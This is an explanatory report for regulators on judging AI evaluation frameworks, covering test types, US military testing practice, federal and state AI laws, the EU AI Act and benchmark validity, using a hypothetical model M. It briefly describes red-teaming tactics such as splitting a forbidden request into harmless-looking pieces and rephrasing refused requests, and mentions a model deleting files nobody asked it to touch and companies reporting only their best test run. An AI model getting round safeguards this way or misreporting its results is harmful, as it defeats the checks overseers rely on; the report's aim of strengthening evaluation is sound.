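# Judging AI evaluations: what makes a testing framework credible to regulators

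## What AI evaluations are and what regulators use them for

An AI evaluation is a planned test that produces evidence about what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures that prevent harmful use or behaviour, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers, or monitoring its users. A system's guardrails are its safeguards and the limits they are meant to enforce. Governments increasingly rely on evaluations to decide whether a system stays within those limits, although the companies that build the systems run or pay for most of the tests. An evaluation framework is a set of rules for which tests to run, who runs them and how, which thresholds apply, how testers report the results, and how officials use them.

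Even a modest claim raises most of the difficulties of judging an evaluation. Suppose a company claims that version 3 of its model M, with its release safeguards, gives usable help with fewer than 1% of a defined class of cyberattack requests. The company sent M 500 such requests and got usable help twice, a rate of 0.4%. An official has to decide whether to rely on that figure.

### What testers examine, and how

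A capability test shows what a model can do when someone tries hard to bring it out, such as whether M can write working attack code with its safeguards switched off. A behaviour test shows what the model tends to do in use, such as whether M deletes files that nobody asked it to touch. The company's claim is about safeguards, not capability or behaviour, and a low rate of usable help is no evidence of what M could do for a thief who copied it and removed the filters.

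Testers can also examine the whole system in use, meaning the model, the software around it and the people who work with it. A system can be unsafe even if its model is sound. For example, if a hospital connects M to its patient records and gives every employee the same password, testing M alone will not reveal the problem.

The simplest kind of test is the automated benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with software to score the answers. The company's 500 requests are one example. In early 2024, a San Francisco company took a one-year contract to build test sets for Pentagon uses of language models, including sorting findings from after-action reports (DefenseScoop, 2024). In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people or other AI systems look for inputs that defeat the safeguards. For example, a tester might break one forbidden request to M into ten harmless-looking ones. A human trial measures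 what people achieve with the system. Researchers could set two groups of novices the same hacking exercise, give only one group access to M, and compare how many in each group finish.

A field test runs the system in real or realistic conditions. For example, some self-driving cars record when the AI and the human driver disagree, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), part of a study for the US Department of the Air Force. Benchmarks are cheap and easy to repeat, but they resemble actual use the least. Human trials and field tests resemble it more closely but cost far more, which is one reason so many company reports are full of benchmark scores.

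### Where "test and evaluation" comes from

"Test and evaluation" is a military term. The US Air Force brought its testing of aircraft and missiles under one organisation in 1951, partly to reduce its rate of aircraft accidents. According to the National Academies, testing in Air Force practice means collecting data, while evaluation means analysing the data and comparing expected with actual performance to inform a decision. A written master plan governs both. It sets the criteria for judging the system, the points at which officials decide whether to continue, and the thresholds the system has to reach, so that nobody can quietly choose a pass mark after seeing the results.

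The Air Force traditionally tested systems in two separate phases. In developmental testing, engineers check parts, software and finished aircraft against the technical specifications and the contract. Operational testing then measures whether the kind of personnel who will use the system can accomplish the mission with it, in conditions as close as possible to combat. A system that passes is ready for the field, and one that fails goes back to developmental testing.

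Congress created a separate office for operational testing in 1983, after M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed tests. The office's director reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office to the Pentagon (2026). The people who build and buy a weapon are therefore not the only ones who judge whether it works.

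This arrangement suits systems that are eventually finished, which AI systems rarely are. The National Academies considered it certain that deployed models would encounter conditions absent from their training data and behave unexpectedly. Developers then retrain the model, which needs testing again under both the old and new conditions. The study concluded that processes with a clear line between the two phases fail for AI, although they had served most Air Force weapons well for 70 years.

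The Defense Department made its main attempts to adapt in 2024. In May, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2024) released four frameworks. The first covers the model and its data. The second covers the people using it, including how far they trust it and how much mental effort it demands. The other two cover how the model fits with surrounding systems and how it performs in the field. For field performance, CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) kept the old operational standard of representative missions in a realistic environment against realistic adversaries.

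In December, the Department of Defense followed with a binding manual, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which separates the data that developers use to train and tune a model from the data that testers use to judge it. Developers and testers share one test set, so that both measure the same thing. Testers keep a second, independent set to themselves, which has no items in common with the other data and includes unfamiliar examples to test how the model performs when conditions change. However, the manual does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, the techniques behind today's chatbots and AI agents, because the department considered its test procedures for them immature.

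The Department of Defense published two guidebooks in 2025, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* in February and the *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* in September. The second warns that "black box" components, whose inner workings testers cannot inspect, lead to unknown performance in any untested scenario.

By then the department was cutting back its testers. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganisation of the operational test office. Its authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 and the number of programmes it oversees from 265 to 173, according to Senator Warren's office. Staff told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that they each now had more programmes to cover, some in fields they did not know. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concludes that the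 changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The Pentagon responds that the cuts save money, as Terrill reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The office has also removed its public reports from its website.

By contrast, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), part of the annual defence law, required the Pentagon to set up a team by June 2026 to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework is due in June 2027. By January 2028 the department must have used it to assess every major AI system, which includes only deployed systems that have at least 500 users a year and whose failure would have serious consequences.

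A few weeks after that law passed, Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. It lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate and calls for the newest models to reach military users within 30 days of public release. Hegseth argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He has a point, because a military that tests for two years will field models that are two years old. But 30 days leaves little room for a traditional operational test. The strategy also creates a board that can waive any requirement that is not in statute. This matters to legislators because the board could waive a testing duty that exists only in a department manual, but not one that Congress has written into law.

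The offices in charge either disclose little or are short of staff. CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office after a September 2026 executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage, and its website now names only two of its leaders, according to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon office that has overseen responsible military use of AI since 2022 had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Defence practice remains a good source of methods for a civilian regulator, but it is a weaker model for keeping testers in place.

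### Evaluation, audit and assurance

People use these three words loosely, but the differences matter when someone has to rely on the result. An evaluation produces evidence about a system. The company's 500 requests to M are an evaluation, which nobody outside the company has looked at yet.

An audit examines whether a company's claims are true and its practices meet a stated standard. An auditor checking the claim about M would want to see the records of all 500 requests, confirm that the company tested version 3 and not an earlier one, and find out whether staff followed their own written procedure. The auditor might also send M some new requests, so an audit can include evaluations.

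Assurance is a conclusion that an independent practitioner draws from evidence and states for others to rely on. The idea comes from accounting. In a comment to the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the accounting firm PwC proposed a two-step version for AI, which NTIA cites in *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024). Management first asserts in writing that its system meets a standard, and a third party then gives assurance on that assertion. Another commenter wanted assurance reports to follow a consistent format and state the criteria, the level of assurance, any limitations, and the responsibilities of the auditor and management. Readers need these details to judge how far they can rely on a report.

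Governments define "testing" and "evaluation" differently. In *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), CDDO, a British government digital office, uses "testing" for work on the whole system and "evaluation" for work on the model alone, and says the two together produce assurance. A British department could therefore report a satisfactory "evaluation" of a model that did not cover the filters around it, so an official should check the definitions before interpreting the score.

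### Four uses of a result

An overseer may use an evaluation to check a company's claim. NTIA notes that this is attractive because the question tends to have a yes-or-no answer and consumer protection law already provides remedies for false claims. The drawback is that the company chooses the claim. If its "defined class" of cyberattack requests contains only crude ones that any model would refuse, the claim about M can be true but worthless. NTIA therefore treats evaluation as a separate type when the criteria do not depend on the company's claims.

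Some laws and company policies also set a threshold, an evaluation result at which the company has to do something, such as add safeguards or notify an authority. A developer that likes high scores in its advertising may then have reason to prefer a low score when a high one brings obligations.

Evaluations also inform decisions to buy or release AI systems. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, so officials who have never thought of themselves as regulators now read test results before signing contracts. Unlike most regulators, a buyer can make access for its own testers a condition of the sale. It also has to ask a narrower question than the company did, because a rate measured on M in general is little evidence of what the rate will be when the agency's own staff use M in the agency's own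 software.

The last use is investigating incidents. If an intruder is found to have used M, investigators will want to repeat the requests on the same version, with the same safeguards and settings, to see whether the failure recurs. They can do so only if the company kept that version and its records. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*, a draft of part of the defence bill for fiscal 2027, includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the Defense Department. Investigators could start from such reports.

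### The chain from test to decision

Between the company's 500 requests and an official's decision lie seven links.

| Link | What the overseer needs to know | How it could break for model M |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Which version, safeguards and uses does the finding cover? | The company tested version 2 and released version 3. |
| Measure | Does the test capture the risk in question? | The scoring software counts any answer that opens with an apology as a refusal, even when attack code follows. |
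| Conduct | Did the testers try hard enough? | They sent each request once, in plain words, while real attackers rephrase and retry. |
| Statistics | Do the numbers support the conclusion? | Two successes in 500 do not rule out a true rate above 1%. |
| Evaluator | Is the tester competent and free to report bad news? | The evaluator hopes for another contract from the company. |
| Report | Does the report include everything that matters? | The company ran the test four times and published the best run. |
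| Verification | Can anyone confirm that the test took place as described? | The company deleted the records. |

If any one link fails, the result is unreliable, however strong the others are. Testing with 50,000 requests is no better than testing with 500 if the software scores the answers wrongly, and a completely honest evaluator can still test the wrong version. M may still be as safe as the company believes, but an unreliable result gives the official no good grounds for saying so.

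### Who holds the evidence

These checks are hard in practice because the company controls most of what an overseer would need for them. It holds the system, so outsiders test M on the company's terms and need its agreement to test M without safeguards. The company also has the data, including records of the test and of how customers use M. Often it also hires the evaluator, which creates a conflict of interest.

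Trade secrecy adds to the difficulty. NTIA noted that protecting confidential information may make it hard for others to replicate an evaluation. It also quoted a comment from Consumer Reports, the American consumer organisation, that what auditors can do depends heavily on the information they can get.

Legal independence does not solve this by itself. The Pentagon's operational test office is backed by statute, but GAO found that when work stopped on a support contract in 2025, the office's access to test data was disrupted for about two months because the contractor had been managing the data. A civilian regulator dealing with an AI company usually starts from a weaker position. It can copy the manual's approach of keeping an independent test set that developers never see, but if a model like M runs only on the company's own servers, every secret question reaches the company the first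 time a tester asks it.

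## Establishing which rules apply and what decision depends on the result

An official who receives the company's figure of 0.4% needs to read the law before examining the test, because the figure could be decisive under one rule and irrelevant under another. The official has to find out which rule applies to M, what decision depends on the result, who must run the test, who may check it, and which terms the rule leaves undefined.

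The decision matters most, because it determines what the test has to measure. An agency deciding whether M is too dangerous to release needs to know what M can do with its safeguards off. A consumer protection office deciding whether the company's advertising is true needs only the claim and the evidence for it. The 500 requests would help the office but be close to useless to the agency.

The verb in the legal text also matters. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" to cover outsiders assessing, evaluating, auditing or verifying an AI system, but in law these verbs can carry very different rights. For example, a right to audit a company's procedures may not include a right to send M any requests.

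### The federal testing process

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", a determination the NSA director makes after consulting other officials.

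The order also created a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model they are building is covered. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". They can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

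The company's 0.4% figure has almost no bearing on whether the order covers M, because the figure is about safeguards and the classified benchmark measures capability. M could be covered even if it refused nearly every harmful request, and a less capable model could fall outside the order without refusing any.

Under the order, the government gets access for up to 30 days before a model is released to trusted partners, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) describes this as access for up to 30 days before models are released, which is easy to misread as public release. The public release may come weeks after the release to partners, and the company may change M's safeguards in between. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company that gave the government two days would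 still be within the limit.

The order does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model, so a bad result cannot formally block M's release. But the government has other powers. In June 2026 it effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by subjecting them to export controls, according to Forlini (2026). It then worked with the company to improve security before the models became available. The government also worked closely with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

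Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. That seems fair, although the system issues no licence. The order does not tie export controls to benchmark scores, so a company whose model scores well has no assurance that the government won't intervene. Officials elsewhere cannot treat a model's release as proof that it passed a federal test.

Few outsiders can check what the test involves. The order classifies the benchmarking process, and Axios reports that the threshold is classified too. The order does not classify the voluntary framework, and the White House said on 3 August that the framework was complete. But it was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and in mid-October, when Conner wrote. Conner lists three open questions: which models the framework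 covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to any regulator outside the United States that hopes to test the same model.

"Trusted partner" also has no established criteria, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that nobody can therefore properly assess whether a firm qualifies. It proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publish criteria, and objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it.

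The Commerce Department also tests models. In May 2026 it signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Those agreements predate the order, which gives Commerce only a consulting role in the classified benchmark. If M's maker tells a buyer that "the US government has tested M", the buyer should ask which agency tested it, under which agreement and for which risk.

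### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
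- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls are working;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no legal duty. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson called it a "statement of principles" and Trump called it "morally binding". NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord leaves room for Congress to turn the four steps into law later.

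Under the accord, the external auditor assesses only whether the company's controls work. M's filters are one such control, and an auditor could reasonably conclude that they operate as designed without estimating how often M gives usable help with an attack. The auditor's reports go to the board committee, so the company makes the decision that depends on them.

The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also lets a company choose between two different jobs. An accounting firm could review M's paperwork, or a technical group could attack M for a month, and either would seem to satisfy the accord. The accord has little room for definitions because one of its two pages consists of signatures, and the companies have started to supply their own. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), for example, says that an independent evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates.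 Anthropic has given a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its risk assessments. That goes further than the accord requires, but another signatory could adopt a weaker definition and still claim to comply.

The accord originally had no dates. In early December the companies agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then.

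Oddly, the auditors start a month before the standards they would presumably audit against are due, and they have no deadline for finishing. In January 2027 every signatory may truthfully say that it has an external auditor, so an official should ask what the auditor has examined so far and against which standard.

The task force could still make the accord more demanding. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force told the companies in October to report incidents. For now, though, the accord consists of promises, and a regulator cannot enforce promises that companies made to somebody else.

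### Proposals in Congress

Two federal proposals would replace these voluntary arrangements with regular outside checks. Both rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), which a government licenses or designates to check AI systems against set criteria. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) still listed both as proposals in October 2026, so no company has to follow either yet.

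The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have IVOs audit frontier models for catastrophic risk twice a year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, would license most IVOs. Press reports of November 2026 call the centre CAISSI. The draft would also override some state AI laws and protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few firms might risk certifying a system that could later cause a disaster. But the draft would also protect careless evaluators, so the licensing body would have to deter carelessness, as the threat of lawsuits does in other professions.

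The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would require very large frontier developers to undergo an IVO assessment every six months to verify that they are mitigating catastrophic risks. The Commerce Department would license the IVOs, and CAISI would develop evaluation frameworks and standards.

A six-month cycle works better for assessing the company than for assessing its model. If an IVO examines version 2 of M in January and the company releases version 3 in March, then until July customers would be using a version that no IVO has examined. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and conditions assessed, and that evaluators should review it whenever the developer updates the model. A legislator who agrees should require a review after each new release as well as every six months.

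Anthropic has also floated a draft bill, which illustrates how the decision a law attaches to a test affects what an evaluator has to show. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" from an AI-enabled biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control of a model. The event would have to be capable of killing at least 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Under such a rule, the government would not act even if the evaluator found that M gave usable help 5% of the time. The evaluator would also have to show that this help could lead to damage on that scale, which is not possible with 500 scored answers alone.

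Kalkar and colleagues object that rules like this put the risks developers choose to focus on ahead of more common harms. They are right that such rules miss some harms. A biased hiring tool, for example, will never reach the threshold. A high threshold is easier to defend when the result is a government order against a company, but legislators can set a lower one for duties such as disclosure or retesting.

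### State laws

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), follows a "trust but verify" design. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) traces this design to an earlier California report on frontier AI policy. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management, because they have much of the technical expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies can then verify the companies' claims about the risks and about how well their practices work.

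The law applies most fully to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved, though they do not have to hire any.

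Few immediate decisions depend on the test results under SB 53. According to Singer and colleagues, the law aims to produce evidence for later policy, because lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act too early and leave the public exposed if they wait. For M, a California official could ask whether the company did what its framework promised. If the framework promises only 500 plain requests, running those is enough to satisfy it. Publication offers some protection, since rivals, journalists and legislators can see how little the company promised, but it does not by itself improve the promise.

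Singer and colleagues list several choices California still has to make, including which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how to sort incident reports. The level of detail matters most for anyone who has to judge a test. Any test, however weak, would satisfy a framework that says only "We test for cyber misuse before release," so an official needs a commitment specific enough to check, such as "we send at least 2,000 requests, with ten rephrasings of each."

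In September 2026 California added two laws about outside evaluators of AI. Under SB 813, an organisation can apply to the state's Government Operations Agency for designation as an IVO by demonstrating "expertise, independence, and documented methods". Organisations that want to act as IVOs need the designation by 2028. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. According to Kalkar and colleagues, neither law requires M's developer to hire an IVO or an auditor. California therefore requires developers to disclose their tests and is building up a supply of qualified outside evaluators, but it does not yet require developers to use them.

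In Illinois, SB 315, which became law in July 2026, does require large frontier developers to undergo an independent third-party audit of catastrophic risk every year from 2028. The auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies, but the law names no authority to decide which auditors qualify. Unless regulations name one, M's maker would presumably choose its own auditor and vouch for that auditor's competence.

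"Financially independent" will be difficult to apply. If the company pays for the audit, the auditor has a financial tie to it, so the term must permit some fees. It is unclear whether the term also covers an auditor that gets 40% of its income from one developer, or one that also sells that developer consulting services. An Illinois official should settle this before 2028 so that it isn't left to the first dispute over an audit.

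New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective 1 January 2027, is closer to SB 53. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Like SB 53, it relies mainly on the company's own testing. Officials can still learn a good deal about an evaluation from an incident report, because it may describe a failure that the published tests missed.

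Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, creates a voluntary pilot in which the state can approve up to five IVOs, chosen by the Department of Consumer Protection. The IVOs assess AI systems against risk standards that the state sets. A company whose system passes can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases, so the person relying on the result may be a judge. Suppose a clinic sues M's maker after an intruder uses M to break into its records. If the company cites its verification, the judge would need to know whether the IVO had examined version 3 with the safeguards that were running that day. A law that gives verification weight in court should say which version and uses the verification covers.

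Two other states have gone less far. Virginia has commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful. An Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence that the state could revoke if an IVO lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. The bill would let each IVO choose which risks to assess, so if it passes, Ohio officials should check what a licence covers before they read the IVO's conclusions.

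### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes a direct duty to test. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. If M exceeded that threshold, its provider would have to evaluate it with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and conduct and document adversarial testing.

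The Act does not require the provider to use an outside evaluator. The Commission published the Code of Practice in July 2025 as a voluntary way to show compliance, and companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have "adequately qualified" independent external evaluators test their models, in addition to their own tests. To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the specific risk, experience of testing models and suitable information security.

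A signatory can do without outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it has searched early and found nobody qualified. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. A company that relies on a failed search has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but an official should ask to see the call and the replies, because a company could write a call that no one is likely to answer.

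Cyber offence is one of the risks the Code requires signatories to assess. A test like the company's 500 requests would therefore be relevant to EU regulators, but the assessment would also need a capability test. Signatories report their findings to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. For their most capable models, they update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

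The Commission can also evaluate a general-purpose model itself under Article 92, either when the documents it has requested are not enough to judge compliance or when it is investigating systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can appoint independent experts to do the work and request access through the model's programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026.

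Under Article 93, if an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can request that the provider take measures to reduce the risk. It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. None of the American state laws gives an authority a comparable right to obtain M, test it and act on the results.

The strength of this power depends on how "appropriate" is interpreted. Testers limited to the customer interface can repeat the company's 500 requests, but they cannot find out what M would do without its filters. Article 92 leaves the details, including how the Commission selects and involves outside experts, to implementing rules. Before relying on the Commission's access, an official should look up the current rules in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws, and check whether they cover access to the model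 without safeguards, its weights and the company's test records.

### What the texts leave open

Vague access terms have already hindered even an auditor with public authority. Kalkar and colleagues describe a case in Michigan, where the state unemployment agency depended on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, for data about an algorithmic system. When the state's Auditor General asked for data, the agency failed to provide credible, complete and timely answers, which impeded later audits.

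Legislators can borrow better wording from the EU's Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms. Under that law, researchers who want a platform's data must show that the access and time they request are "necessary for, and proportionate to" their research. The company may propose other data or another means of access that would serve the same purpose. For AI systems, Kalkar and colleagues suggest adding a neutral authority to make a binding decision if the two sides cannot agree. There would still be room for argument, but the company would no longer make the final decision.

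When a law does not define a term precisely, the official has to choose a working definition and should write it down before seeing the results. For M, "appropriate access" might mean version 3 with and without its safeguards, the records of all 500 requests, and 20 working days. An official who decides this only after reading a favourable report will be tempted to conclude that whatever access the evaluator had was appropriate.

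The main texts compare as follows.

| Text and status | Who tests | Who verifies | How often | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409; in force since June 2026, voluntary for developers | Federal agencies, with a classified cyber benchmark | The NSA director decides which models are covered | For each covered model, before release to trusted partners | "Trusted partner"; the public cannot see the threshold |
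| White House accord; signed September 2026, voluntary | The company | An external auditor or evaluator, who reports to a board committee | No interval; companies hire auditors by 31 December 2026 | "Independent"; "robust" controls |
| FRONTIER AI Act; bill introduced July 2026 | The developer | IVOs licensed through the Commerce Department | Every six months | Evaluation standards, which CAISI would develop |
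| Great American AI Act; discussion draft, June 2026 | The developer | IVOs, licensed mainly by CAISI | Twice a year | How to treat versions released between audits |
| California SB 53; in force | The developer | Government bodies; outside evaluators are optional | With each new frontier model | How detailed a company's framework must be |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405; enacted September 2026 | Neither law requires a test | Designated IVOs and registered auditors, if a company hires them | No interval; designation by 2028, registration by 2029 | "Expertise"; "independence" |
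| Illinois SB 315; enacted July 2026 | The developer | A third-party auditor | Every year from 2028 | "Competent"; "financially independent"; who decides |
| New York RAISE Act; signed December 2025, effective January 2027 | The developer | The state receives incident reports | Within 72 hours of a serious incident | How detailed a company's framework must be |
| Connecticut HB 5222; enacted May 2026, voluntary pilot | Approved IVOs | The Department of Consumer Protection approves up to five IVOs | No interval | How much weight "evidentiary support" carries in court |
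| EU AI Act and Code of Practice; Act in force, Code voluntary | The provider, plus external evaluators under the Code | The Commission, which can run its own evaluation | Reports at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | "State of the art"; "appropriate" means of access |

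## Checking that the test measures the risk in question

Once an official knows which decision depends on the company's figure of 0.4%, the next step is to check whether the 500 requests reflect the risk behind that decision. Legislators may worry about clinics losing their patient records, but nobody can test that risk directly. The company chose 500 requests to represent it, and may have chosen poorly.

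### From a worry to a test

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, start from the decision to be made and work towards the test. They ask who could cause harm and how, narrow this to a concrete scenario, identify the ability that would make the critical difference to the attacker, and set the level at which that ability becomes dangerous. In their example, an official must decide whether to allow an AI system that might help software developers attack the critical infrastructure they work for. These insiders already know the site and how to program, so testing the system's programming skill would reveal little about the added danger. They may not know how to move between computers on the network without setting off security software, so the test should measure whether the system can help with that.

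The same steps for model M might look like this.

| Step | For model M |
|---|---|
| Harm | An intruder copies a clinic's patient records |
| Actor | A criminal who can program but has never broken into a network |
| Path to harm | Find an unpatched server, obtain attack code that works on it, get in, reach the database, copy it |
| Ability or behaviour the path needs | M, with its safeguards on, supplies the attack code when asked |
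| Task that stands for it | 500 requests for attack code, sent to version 3 |
| Threshold | Usable help with fewer than 1% of the requests |

If the fourth row had named an ability instead, the tester would have switched M's safeguards off. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind uses tests of dangerous capabilities to decide whether a model needs safeguards, and red-teaming to decide whether the safeguards are enough.

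The tested task may not be part of the path an attacker would take. A criminal may get into the clinic by sending a receptionist a convincing email, without ever needing attack code, and the 500 requests would not have tested that route. This gap is common because testers use the tests that already exist. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) links benchmark scores to the steps of several attack scenarios, but its first results rely on just two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, for every step. It lists the lack of benchmarks for social engineering (tricking people) as a limitation.

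It can also break between M's answers and the score, because somebody has to decide what counts as "usable help". In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) showed how much this decision can affect the result. They collected answers from 13 open models and scored the same answers with the methods of five well-known safety benchmarks. On one benchmark's prompts, its own scorer judged 97% of the answers unsafe, another judged about 45% unsafe, and the strictest judged only 12% unsafe. The first counted almost anything that looked like an answer as unsafe, while the strictest required specific harmful details.

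The company's two successes in 500 could therefore be 20 under a different but defensible scorer. An official should ask for the scoring instructions and have an expert read a sample of the answers, especially from the 498 the company counted as harmless. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, also tells evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgement on a representative sample.

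The threshold also needs to be justified. Gekker and colleagues want a threshold to be easy to measure, closely tied to the threat, and clear enough that experts will agree on whether a model has crossed it. The 1% limit is easy to measure, but the company has not tied it to any threat. If each request had an independent 0.4% chance of success, an attacker who sent 100 requests would have a 33% chance of getting usable help at least once. At 1%, the chance would be 63%.

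The rate also has to be combined with how often people make such requests. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse by the share of such requests in real use. Claude 3 Haiku refused similar shares of self-harm requests (97.8%) and hateful ones (95.1%), but because people made hateful requests more often, the estimated exposure to hateful content was about seven times as high. Suppose M handles 50 million requests a day and one in 10,000, or 5,000 a day, belongs to the defined class. A rate of 0.4% then means 20 usable answers a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on what people could do with those answers.

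Companies may promise this kind of reasoning without showing it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to make a "compelling case" that it has mapped the most likely and consequential threats. The paper scores the precision of the developer's method at 25% because the developer does not explain in its policy how it will make that case. An official can ask the company to fill in the table above.

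### Evidence that a test is valid

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers cannot observe traits such as personality directly and have to argue that a questionnaire captures them. AI evaluators likewise cannot observe a model's "safety" directly.

The easiest evidence to gather is expert review of the test items. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) describes content validity as whether a measure covers the full scope of the concept. For M, an official could ask a few professional penetration testers, who break into networks with the owner's permission, to list what attackers would ask for and compare the list with the 500 requests. If 450 of the requests concern old flaws in web servers, the 0.4% mostly describes how M responds to that kind of request.

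Agreement with other tests is also evidence. Two tests of the same risk should rank models in roughly the same order, and their rankings should agree less with those of tests for something else. The most persuasive evidence is that the test predicts real outcomes. To check this, the company could take a month of customer requests in the defined class, have experts judge M's answers, and see whether the rate is close to 0.4%. Few outsiders can do this, because the company holds the logs.

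Test designers often provide little of this evidence. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. They narrowed these to 2,189 by keyword, then to 522 with an AI model. From those, 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. They coded how each paper defined its subject, chose its tasks, scored the answers and supported its claims.

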